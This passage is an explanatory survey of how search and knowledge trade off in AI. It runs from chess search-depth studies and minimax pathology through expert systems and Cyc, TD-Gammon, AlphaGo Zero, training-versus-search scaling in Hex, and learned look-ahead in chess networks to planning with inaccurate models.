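Part of the decline may come from draws rather than from deeper search no longer finding better moves. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play well, so two strong programs will draw many of their games even if one evaluates the position better. Other researchers have measured how often a program chooses a different move when it searches one ply deeper. For Crafty, the rate stayed at around 15% to 17% from 9 to 14 plies. This rate doesn't measure how much better the new moves were, and many may have been only slightly better or no better at all.

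In the newsgroup thread, Junghanns drew a more general rule from his group's results: the worse a program's knowledge, the more it gains from search and the later its returns start to diminish. Guid and Bratko also found, in more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, that the quality of the evaluation affects how the returns diminish. The rule makes sense, since a program with a poor evaluation makes more mistakes that a deeper search can catch. It also implies that, of two programs, the one with worse knowledge may benefit more from a faster computer.

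### Two programs that played Lines of Action

*Search and Knowledge in Lines of Action* (Darse Billings and Yngvi Björnsson, 2004) compared a fast program with one that used more knowledge of the game. Lines of Action is a two-player game on a chessboard in which each side tries to join all its pieces into one connected group. The fast program, YL, examined 22 times as many positions per second as MONA, which evaluated each position in more detail.

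YL scored 81% against MONA when both programs had 2 seconds per move, but 65.75% when they had 128 seconds, although YL always examined far more positions. Its lead shrank from about 252 Elo points to 113, or about 23 points for each doubling of the time. If the trend continued, the two programs would be equal at roughly an hour per move.

An older version of YL did play MONA at 8 hours per move, and lost 7 to 1. This fits the trend, but eight games are weak evidence by themselves. Ignoring draws, two equally strong programs would produce a result at least that lopsided in MONA's favour about 3.5% of the time. YL had also improved since then.

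The main experiment shows how the value of knowledge relative to search changes with the time per move. At 2 seconds per move, MONA's extra knowledge made up for much less than the 22-fold reduction in search it caused. If the programs really would be equal at an hour per move, the same knowledge would exactly make up for that reduction at an hour, and more than make up for it at longer times.

Playing each program against a slower copy of itself would, on its own, have suggested the opposite: that YL would pull further ahead of MONA as both got more time. By Junghanns's rule, YL should gain more than MONA from each doubling of its time in such a test, because its poorer evaluation leaves more mistakes for search to correct.

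This goes wrong because two copies of YL misjudge the same things. If YL doesn't rate a certain formation as weak, neither copy will exploit it, and the one that searches deeper wins by seeing further in other respects. MONA does exploit it. More time then helps MONA avoid the tactical mistakes that lost it games at 2 seconds per move, but it does less to correct YL's misjudgements, which may concern things that happen 20 or 30 plies later. This is very close to what Berliner and his colleagues meant by tactical sufficiency. Their Lotech had gained more per ply than Hitech, as YL would in self-play, but they still expected Hitech, the better-informed program, to win.

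Billings and Björnsson tested only two programs in one game, and the programs differed in more than speed and knowledge. The fast program, YL, was still ahead at 128 seconds per move, which is close to the time tournament chess players get. Its design was the better choice for winning games on the computers of 2004.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

All of these researchers assumed that a deeper search gives a better decision, or at least not a worse one. Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered that this can be false. *Search Versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, recounts that Beal built a simple mathematical model to explain why minimax makes evaluations more reliable, and found to his surprise that in the model minimax made them slightly less reliable. Nau called the effect search-depth pathology.

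In a hypothetical game, every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A program's evaluation misjudges 10% of positions, and its errors are independent. The program then looks one ply ahead instead of evaluating the position directly.

If the position is lost, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The program will wrongly evaluate the position as won if it misjudges either of them, which has a chance of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the position is won but only one of the moves wins, the program will miss the win if it misjudges that move and evaluates the other correctly, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If both moves win, the program will miss the win only if it misjudges both, which has a chance of 0.1², or 1%.

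The average depends on how common these cases are. In the first column of results below, wins and losses are scattered at random in the same proportions at every depth, so about 62% of positions are wins for the player to move. Most of those have only one winning move. In the second column, the two moves in any position always lead to the same result, and half of all positions are wins for the player to move.

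| Plies searched | Error rate, results scattered at random | Error rate, both moves lead to the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 0.3% |

When results are random, searching four plies deep nearly doubles the error rate. The search takes the best of several uncertain values, so an error in any of them can decide the outcome, and nothing in the tree corrects it. The increase depends on the search stopping before the end of the game, where the program could use the rules instead of its evaluation, and on the evaluation being no more accurate deep in the tree than at the top.

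The second column suggests one reason real games mostly escape the pathology. A player who is a rook ahead will usually still be winning after any sensible move, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar true values. An error about one position matters less when the values assigned to the others lead to the right answer. The column is an extreme case, since the player's choice of move would make no difference. But Beal, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams all concluded that similarity between neighbouring positions explained the success of minimax, and Nau found in a simulation that strong similarity could make the pathology disappear.

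Judea Pearl disagreed in 1984. He accepted that enough similarity would remove the problem, but didn't think chess had enough, because a player who tries can ruin almost any good position in a move or two. His explanation was that real games are full of traps, where one blunder ends the game or decides it at once. A program can accurately evaluate positions that close to the end, and a deeper search finds more of them.

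Aleksander Sadikov, Bratko and Igor Kononenko tested both explanations on a real endgame, king and rook against king. Computer tables give the exact number of moves to checkmate for each of its 28,056 distinct positions. The researchers added random errors of a chosen size to these numbers and then searched up to 32 plies. Neighbouring positions have similar values, and White can easily blunder away the rook, so if either explanation were sufficient, the values should have become more accurate with depth, but mostly they didn't.

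White still played better with a deeper search, and Sadikov and colleagues explained why. White chooses the move with the fewest estimated moves to mate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is more likely to be too low than too high. Minimax therefore made White's prospects look too good in almost every position. This bias shifted all the values by roughly the same amount, so it changed the order of the moves little, and a program needs only the order to choose a move. After the researchers corrected for the bias, the errors did fall sharply with depth, at least when the original noise was modest.

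How well White played depended on how noisy the evaluation was. When the typical error was a quarter of a move, White played almost perfectly with no search. With larger errors, up to about three moves, play improved as the search got deeper and then levelled off, at a worse level when the evaluation was noisier. With a typical error of five moves, White couldn't give checkmate within the 50 moves allowed. The researchers had not given their program the ability to recognise checkmate, so it relied on the noisy evaluation even at 32 plies. An ordinary chess program would have no difficulty giving checkmate at that depth, which is enough to reach checkmate from every winning position in the set.

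## The claim that real-world problems need knowledge more than search

While chess programmers were gaining rating points from deeper search, a group at Stanford University drew the opposite lesson from building expert systems for chemistry and medicine. Expert systems apply rules that their builders get from human specialists. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977) concluded from a decade of this work that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of drawing inferences.

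### DENDRAL and MYCIN

Feigenbaum and his colleagues began the first of these programs, DENDRAL, in 1965. It worked out how the atoms in a molecule are connected, which chemists often don't know even when they know what the atoms are. One clue is the molecule's mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments it breaks into. DENDRAL first inferred from the spectrum which groups of atoms the molecule probably contained. It then generated every structure that fitted those groups, predicted the spectrum of each, and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the data.

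In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (conference paper 1987, journal version 1991), Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum show how knowledge shrank this search for a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N.

| Source of knowledge | Structures left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 2.9 times |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11 times |
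| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 times |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 | 1.1 million times |

A computer 43 million times faster could have searched the whole list blindly in the same time, but talking to chemists was easier. The first four sources together shorten the list by a factor of only about 40, while the last shortens it by another factor of a million. But that last source adds a second measurement of the molecule as well as the NMR rules for interpreting it, and the rules would have excluded nothing without the measurement. The example therefore shows the value of facts about the case as much as the value of stored knowledge.

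DENDRAL was also better than any chemist at searching for the possible structures under given constraints. But at interpreting instrument data, it rivalled experts only on the few families of molecules for which it had specialist rules. This contrast is better evidence for Feigenbaum's conclusion because the search method was the same in both cases.

MYCIN, which the Stanford group built in the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. Under one of its rules, if bacteria from a blood culture were rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), and the patient's defences were weak, this was evidence of strength 0.6 that the bacteria were *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To test one, it found the rules that could establish it, then checked each rule's conditions by applying further rules or asking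 the doctor. In 90% of cases in a preliminary evaluation, most of a panel of experts rated its decisions the same as their own or as good.

The group then replaced MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules about lung disease to make a program called PUFF. Getting these rules took less than 50 hours with a specialist. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with an expert's diagnosis about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match Feigenbaum required.

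PUFF shows that a simple inference method can be enough once the rules are good. It doesn't show whether a better method would have helped, since the group changed only the rules. Both evaluations also measured agreement with experts, not whether patients got better, so a program that did better than the experts would have scored lower for disagreeing with them.

### The knowledge principle and the breadth hypothesis

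Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this experience into what they called the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs a task at a high level mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task. In their account, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last until the system is about as competent as an ordinary practitioner, which takes 50 to 1,000 rules for many narrow tasks. Up to that level, adding knowledge is much more worthwhile than adding search. Beyond it, further rules mostly cover rare cases, and knowledge and search are about equally worthwhile.

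The argument against relying on search is that the possibilities multiply with every step. Suppose each step of a plan offers ten options and a program can examine a million combinations. It can then plan 6 steps ahead, and a computer a thousand times faster can plan 9. If the program instead has enough knowledge to rule out seven of the ten options at each step, it can plan between 12 and 13 steps ahead on the original computer.

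The calculation assumes that the program dismisses the right seven. In chess, the rules define the legal moves and determine who has won, so a program can find some of its mistakes by searching further. Someone trying to revive a failing company has no list of legal moves and no rule for deciding which plans have succeeded. They can only use knowledge to rule options out, and if they rule out the best one, planning further ahead with the same knowledge won't lead them to reconsider it.

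Some steps in solving a problem also have to be carried out in the real world. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that a million people looking for a cure for cancer wouldn't find one in a fifth of a second. Each experiment takes months or years, and its result determines which experiments are worth doing next.

They made an exception for chess. A chess program only has to beat the best human player, so the target stays fixed, and a big enough gain in speed could reach it. Deep Blue reached it ten years later, although it also had a lot of chess knowledge.

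An expert system that relies on specific knowledge fails badly just outside its field. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin disease program that diagnoses a rusty old car with measles. Their breadth hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour in unfamiliar situations often depends on increasingly general knowledge, such as the fact that only living things get diseases, and on analogy with distant subjects. For example, an engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit may think of it as plumbing and look for leaks.

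Lenat and Feigenbaum drew part of their evidence from Lenat's program Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and new rules of thumb in half a dozen fields. It ran for several thousand hours of computer time. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but decided that the program lacked everyday knowledge of the world. He had no version of Eurisko with that knowledge for comparison. He and Feigenbaum accepted that the evidence for breadth was weaker, so they called the claim a hypothesis and not a principle.

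### What became of Cyc

Lenat had started a project called Cyc in 1984 to supply the missing knowledge. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, entering what each writer had assumed readers already knew. For a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal, for example, they would enter that coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a useful knowledge base would need under a million entries, 200 person-years of work, $50 million and about a decade. They expected that Cyc would then learn faster by reading than from people typing, and would eventually make its own discoveries.

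Cyc took far more work than that, and it never reached the point of teaching itself by reading. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc did have commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find suitable patients for clinical studies.

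Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, note that other methods, including neural networks, have since made great progress on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind, such as translation and understanding speech. They still consider it an open question how far a system can get without the kind of everyday knowledge Cyc was meant to hold. Restricted access to Cyc has made this question harder to settle, since outsiders could do little to test what its knowledge added.

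Cyc's history is strong evidence against the plan of typing in common sense until a program can learn the rest. It is much weaker evidence about whether broad knowledge is useful. Language models have learned a very wide range of everyday knowledge from text, and they easily handle sentences that Lenat and Feigenbaum used to show why breadth matters, such as "The box is in the pen." Lenat still argued for explicit rules, but in combination with language models. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, propose this combination because people can inspect every step of a Cyc-style argument and see where each fact came from.

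### Specialists in fields without a right answer

Expert systems need experts worth copying. In 1983 the psychologist James Voss and his colleagues studied expertise in a much more open field than chemistry. They asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and to explain how they would increase production. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists with other specialities, chemists, and undergraduates.

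The Soviet specialists gave the best answers, followed by the other political scientists. The chemists did about as badly as the students, so general scientific training evidently didn't make up for not knowing the subject. The specialists spent about a quarter of their answers working out what the problem was, including its history and the political limits on any solution. The students did almost none of this and went straight to proposing solutions.

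But nobody could try the plans, so the researchers could judge only how well people had analysed the problem and argued for their solutions, not whether the plans would have produced more grain. A specialist can be good at proposing plausible plans and finding obvious flaws in them without being able to tell which plan will work.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when an expert's judgement is worth trusting, but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had spent his studying experts who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they set two conditions for trusting an expert's judgement. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long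 practice with quick and clear feedback.

Fire commanders generally meet both conditions. At a fire, they usually thought of just one option, though Klein had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying out that option and changed or replaced it only if they saw a problem. This very narrow search works because the first idea is usually good. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive.

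Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events for many years and found that the experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex to predict that far ahead. They may be right, but Tetlock's result doesn't establish it, because experts who wait ten years to find out whether they were right would also fail to learn any patterns that do exist. In that case, a forecaster with far more past cases to learn from might do better.

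People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients, but each correct prediction gave him more reason to trust his intuition.

The doctor could not have discovered his mistake by thinking harder about his record of successes. He needed to compare the patients he touched with those he didn't. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is no guide either, since it often depends on how consistent the available information is, even when that information is poor. More deliberation could make the problem worse by producing a more coherent story.

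Simple formulas often predict better than experts when cues are weak. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, formulas were more accurate than people in 63, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this advantage to consistency, since a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same information. But showing that a formula works still requires a record of past outcomes, which rarely exists for long-term policy decisions.

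The knowledge principle therefore depends on specialists getting good feedback. Copying their rules makes sense in chemistry, where new measurements can expose a bad rule. In a field where specialists have never had good feedback, a program that copies them may sound as confident as they do but have very little skill. Lenat and Feigenbaum partly allowed for this by advising researchers to avoid tasks that no one yet understands well enough to do.

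### Two replies

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in 1991 with *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He complained that they had gone straight from broad claims about intelligence to a construction plan without explaining what it means for a machine to know something. An encyclopedia is useful to people who already deal with the world it describes. A statement's meaning depends on the situation and on what someone is doing, and adding more statements doesn't supply that context.

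At first the nurses couldn't say how they recognised an infection, which suggests that much working knowledge isn't stored as statements. But researchers who questioned them about specific incidents identified the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature, and used them to train new nurses. So people can sometimes write down unspoken knowledge with a lot of effort, but doing this for everything people know would be much harder.

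In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a practical case against hand-entered knowledge. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation have worked best. Researchers keep building their own understanding into programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning on a larger scale. Chess is one of Sutton's examples, though an imperfect one, because Deep Blue also used hand-entered knowledge.

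In the essay, Sutton objects to building what people have already discovered into programs, and to the time researchers spend entering it. He accepts that the world is endlessly complex, and wants programs that can discover this complexity for themselves. Learning is a way of getting knowledge, so the essay doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant, though people often cite it as if it did.

Sutton and Lenat do disagree here. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program that starts with little knowledge would learn slowly, so people had to enter a large store of knowledge by hand first. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who hoped to avoid this work. Large neural networks turned out to be a better way to acquire broad knowledge than typing it in. But they needed vast amounts of text, which fits the claim that a capable system has to know a great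 deal.

Feigenbaum's own group had already shown that a program could find useful rules for itself. A later program, META-DENDRAL, used search to produce knowledge, much as Sutton recommends. It examined the spectra of known molecules, generated possible rules for how molecules break up and kept those that the evidence supported. Its rules were about as good as the experts', and for one family of complex molecules they went beyond what chemists had worked out.

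META-DENDRAL had measured spectra to test its rules against. Sutton's main examples (chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision) also give a program clear results to learn from, such as who won a game or whether a transcript matches what the speaker said. A Soviet agriculture minister would have waited years for a harvest that also depended on the weather, and would never have learned what the other plans would have produced.

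## What changed when programs learned their own evaluation

Deep Blue beat Kasparov with an evaluation that people had built by hand. Five years earlier, a backgammon program was already playing close to world-class level with an evaluation it had learned by playing against itself. The program could not have relied on deep search, because each ply of backgammon begins with a dice roll that has 21 possible results, and each result allows about 20 legal moves. That makes more than 400 branches per ply, compared with about 35 in chess.

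*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how TD-Gammon learned. A neural network estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position. Playing both sides, the program used the network to score every legal move and chose the best one. After each move, it adjusted the network to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of a new estimate. For example, if the estimate of White's chances fell from 60% to 50% after a move, the network would then rate positions like the earlier one slightly lower. Over many games, the results affected estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

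The network began by playing at random. After 200,000 games it equalled Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features of the position. Adding those features to the self-taught network made it much stronger than every earlier program. The first version lost to three leading players by 13 points over 51 games in 1991. A later version, trained for longer and searching 2 plies, lost to a former world champion by one point over 40 games.

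These are small samples in a game with dice, but experts who studied the moves were also impressed. One of them, Kit Woolsey, thought TD-Gammon's strengths were the reverse of a chess computer's. It was better than people in "vague positional battles where judgment, not calculation, is the key", and worse in some endgames that a person could calculate. Tesauro expected a 3-ply search to remove many of those endgame errors.

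TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while choosing the move a master would make can depend on much smaller differences. But the positions it compared were all one move away from the same position, so its errors were about equal and it still ranked them correctly. Minimax also worked despite a similar bias in the rook endgame that Sadikov and colleagues studied.

The dice also helped by forcing the program into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays only itself can settle into a narrow style that fails against other opponents.

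### How AlphaGo Zero turned search into knowledge

AlphaGo Zero, which the London company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go from the rules and its own games. Unlike TD-Gammon, it searched during training and learned from what the search found. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win.
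2. A tree search uses the network to explore. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, each of which follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often. It continues like this to the end of the game, when the rules determine the winner.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's and its predictions closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next games.

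At each position in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions it has reached through that move. *U* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves the network favours and turns to others if those go badly.

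Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search rates the positions after B more highly, so it spends 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on B and 400 on A. These shares become the network's new targets, 62.5% for B and 25% for A. After training on enough examples like this, the network will give B the higher probability from the start, and the search can spend its simulations on what comes after B. Unlike a new rule in Newell's Soar, a change to the network's weights affects its output for many positions at once.

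The final result of a game adds knowledge that the search could not have found, because it reflects consequences a hundred or more moves later. The network can therefore learn that a formation is weak long before any search could show why.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and ran a tournament with 5 seconds per move.

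| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 48 of Google's AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0, 2017) | 4 of Google's AI chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 of Google's AI chips | 5,185 |

The full system was rated 2,130 Elo points above the raw network, so search added that much to this particular network at 5 seconds per move. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about 5 games in a million against the full system. But we can't credit search with 2,130 points of the program's strength and knowledge with the rest, because each depended on the other. When training began, the network knew nothing, and the program played at random even with search. The network then learned largely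 from the program's own searches. By the end, it could choose moves without any search and play almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 processors.

The gap probably also overstates how much good play depends on search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess networks, points out that learning to copy a search differs from learning to play without one. The moves a search favors are only a rough guide to which moves win when the rest of the game is played without search. A player without search also reaches different positions from those in the training games. In the Go tournament, the raw network played its most probable move without using its predictions of who would win.

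DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *truth from zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, equivalent to a rating lead of 100 points. AlphaZero examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, although the two ran on very different hardware.

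Search still adds a lot to a learned evaluation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network that rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. That averages 96 points per doubling of search, close to the 100 that Thompson measured with Belle, though the gain per doubling could have fallen steeply over such a wide range.

### The exchange rate in Hex

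Junghanns and Schaeffer had measured a program's missing knowledge by adding errors to correct answers. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the amount of training computation instead. He studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training.

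With the search fixed at 64 positions per move, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, until play was close to perfect. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions on the 9×9 board. For every tenfold increase in training, a player could do with about one-fifteenth of the search and be just as strong. If *T* is training computation and *S* is computation per move, players of equal strength lie roughly along

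*S* ∝ *T*^(−1.2),

since 10^1.2 is about 16.

Suppose a network has taken 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations to train and needs to search 225 positions per move to reach a certain strength. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of Jones's data, gives a cost of about 4.12 million operations per position searched. If further training leaves the network the same size, the trade looks like this:

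| Training operations | Positions searched per move | Operations per move | Moves needed to repay the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 225 | 927 million | |
| 10¹⁶ | 15 | 62 million | 10 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 | 4 million | 1.6 billion |

The trade stops in the last row, because the program has to run its network at least once to choose a move. More training can still make the program stronger, but it can't reduce the compute needed for each move.

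The exchange rate between training and search is a constant ratio, but each tenfold increase in training takes more moves to recoup than the last. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ training operations uses ten times as much extra compute as the previous step and saves a fifteenth as much on each move, so the program must play 150 times as many moves before the savings match the extra training. A program that will play only a few games should therefore get its strength from search, while one that will play billions of moves should train for longer.

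Jones was surprised that computation during training and computation during play could replace each other so easily, because he had thought that much less was needed during play. His explanation is that a search has to deal only with the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

Each snapshot's strength follows an S-shaped curve as its search grows, so more search eventually stops making up for less training. These results also come from Hex on a small board, which is a very simple game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similarly steady gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but those results don't cover how training trades off against search.

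### Grandmaster chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tried to move all of the search in chess into training. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the winning chances after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, it simply chose the move with the highest prediction.

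The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memory, since almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. But against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299, while its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the network's lower rating against programs: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

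The network also receives only the current position, so it can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition. In completely winning positions, it rates many moves as equally good and may drift from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. When the network gave each of its top five moves at least a 99% chance of winning, the researchers had Stockfish choose among them. So the player used some search, but only to finish games it was already winning.

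The researchers also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, with and without search.

| Tournament rating | Most probable move | Best evaluation one ply ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela searching only one ply ahead came within about 50 points of AlphaZero running 400 simulations, so a better network replaced nearly all of that search. Yet Leela still gained 440 points when it went from one ply to 400 simulations, almost as many as the 478 AlphaZero gained.

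In 2020, Stockfish's developers instead kept its fast alpha-beta search and added a neural network to its evaluation. The network is small, and because a move changes only a few squares, it can reuse most of its previous calculation. According to Ruoss and colleagues, it learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, so a fast learned evaluation with a very deep search is still ahead of a network that encodes more knowledge but is paired with a smaller search.

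### Whether the networks search internally

A neural network may search internally even when the program using it has no separate search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't. Using the network's internal activity, they could identify with 92% accuracy the move it should play after the opponent's reply.

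That alone wouldn't show that the network used this information, so the researchers also replaced the activity on the square where the later move would land with activity from a slightly altered position. In one layer, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Changing most other squares had much less effect.

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and following one line for three plies is much less than a full search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network can look as many as seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, though this varied greatly with the position.

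The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't do more computation for a harder position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a Leela network without search on checkmate puzzles. It solved 99.6% of the mate-in-one puzzles but only 70.7% of the mate-in-five puzzles.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network preferred the solution but the final output did not. Most of the solutions were sacrifices, and the later layers tended to replace them with quieter moves. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

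The network's general knowledge that safe moves are usually good outweighed what it had worked out about this position. Saariluoma's chess players made a similar mistake when they chose a familiar checkmate over a shorter one. In 97% of cases, however, the network's own evaluation was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so comparing the two explicitly would have corrected nearly all of its mistakes.

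### Planning with a model that may be wrong

All these programs had the exact rules of the game. A reasoning model without tools has to predict what follows from each step. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is the game program most like it in this respect. MuZero converts the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each move it considers, it predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. From each hidden state, it predicts the best moves and the eventual result. Its tree search runs entirely on these predictions.

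Training compares MuZero's predictions with what happened in real games. The hidden state has to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and results, but it doesn't have to describe the board. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level and set new records on Atari video games. On Atari, where its predictions were probably less accurate, the gain from extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. MuZero could practise on millions of real games with definite scores, but a reasoning model can't practise this way on most open-domain questions.

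Looking further ahead with an inaccurate model can even make decisions worse. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied planners that had to use limited data to estimate how their environment worked. They used a discount factor *γ* to control how far ahead a planner looked. A reward *t* steps away counts *γ*^*t* times as much as an immediate one, so the planner looks roughly 1/(1 − *γ*) steps ahead, which is 10 steps for *γ* = 0.9 and 100 for *γ* = 0.99.

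Their explanation is that a planner can overfit, just as a statistical model with too many adjustable parameters does. For example, a planner can take a safe option or follow a plan with two choices at each step. Every plan is slightly worse than the safe option, but errors in the planner's model make some look better. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan looks better, so that the planner chooses wrongly, is as follows.

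| Steps ahead | Possible plans | Wrong choice if the model overrates 10% of plans | Wrong choice if it overrates 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 3 | 8 | 57% | 8% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 28% |

The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of an error, much as in Beal's and Nau's game trees. But a planner that looks only one step ahead will miss good plans whose benefits come later. The best horizon is somewhere in between, and it gets longer as the model improves.

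Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the planner's loss that reflects both effects. One part falls to zero as *γ* rises to its true value, while the other grows with *γ* and shrinks as the planner gets more data. They also tested the idea on 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true *γ* of 0.99. The planners learned from between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience. On average, the best *γ* for planning was well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data.

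An accurate model doesn't remove the problem if the search tries too few possible futures. In another experiment, the planner had a correct simulator of a robot collecting rock samples, but it could try only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures before each move. An intermediate search depth worked best at all three limits, and the best depth increased with the limit.

A planner can look further ahead in situations where its model is more accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that learned how much its prediction errors would add up from each state and used this to decide how far ahead to plan. The program learned to act well from less experience than the programs the researchers compared it with.

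## How far longer reasoning goes in mathematics, programming and chess

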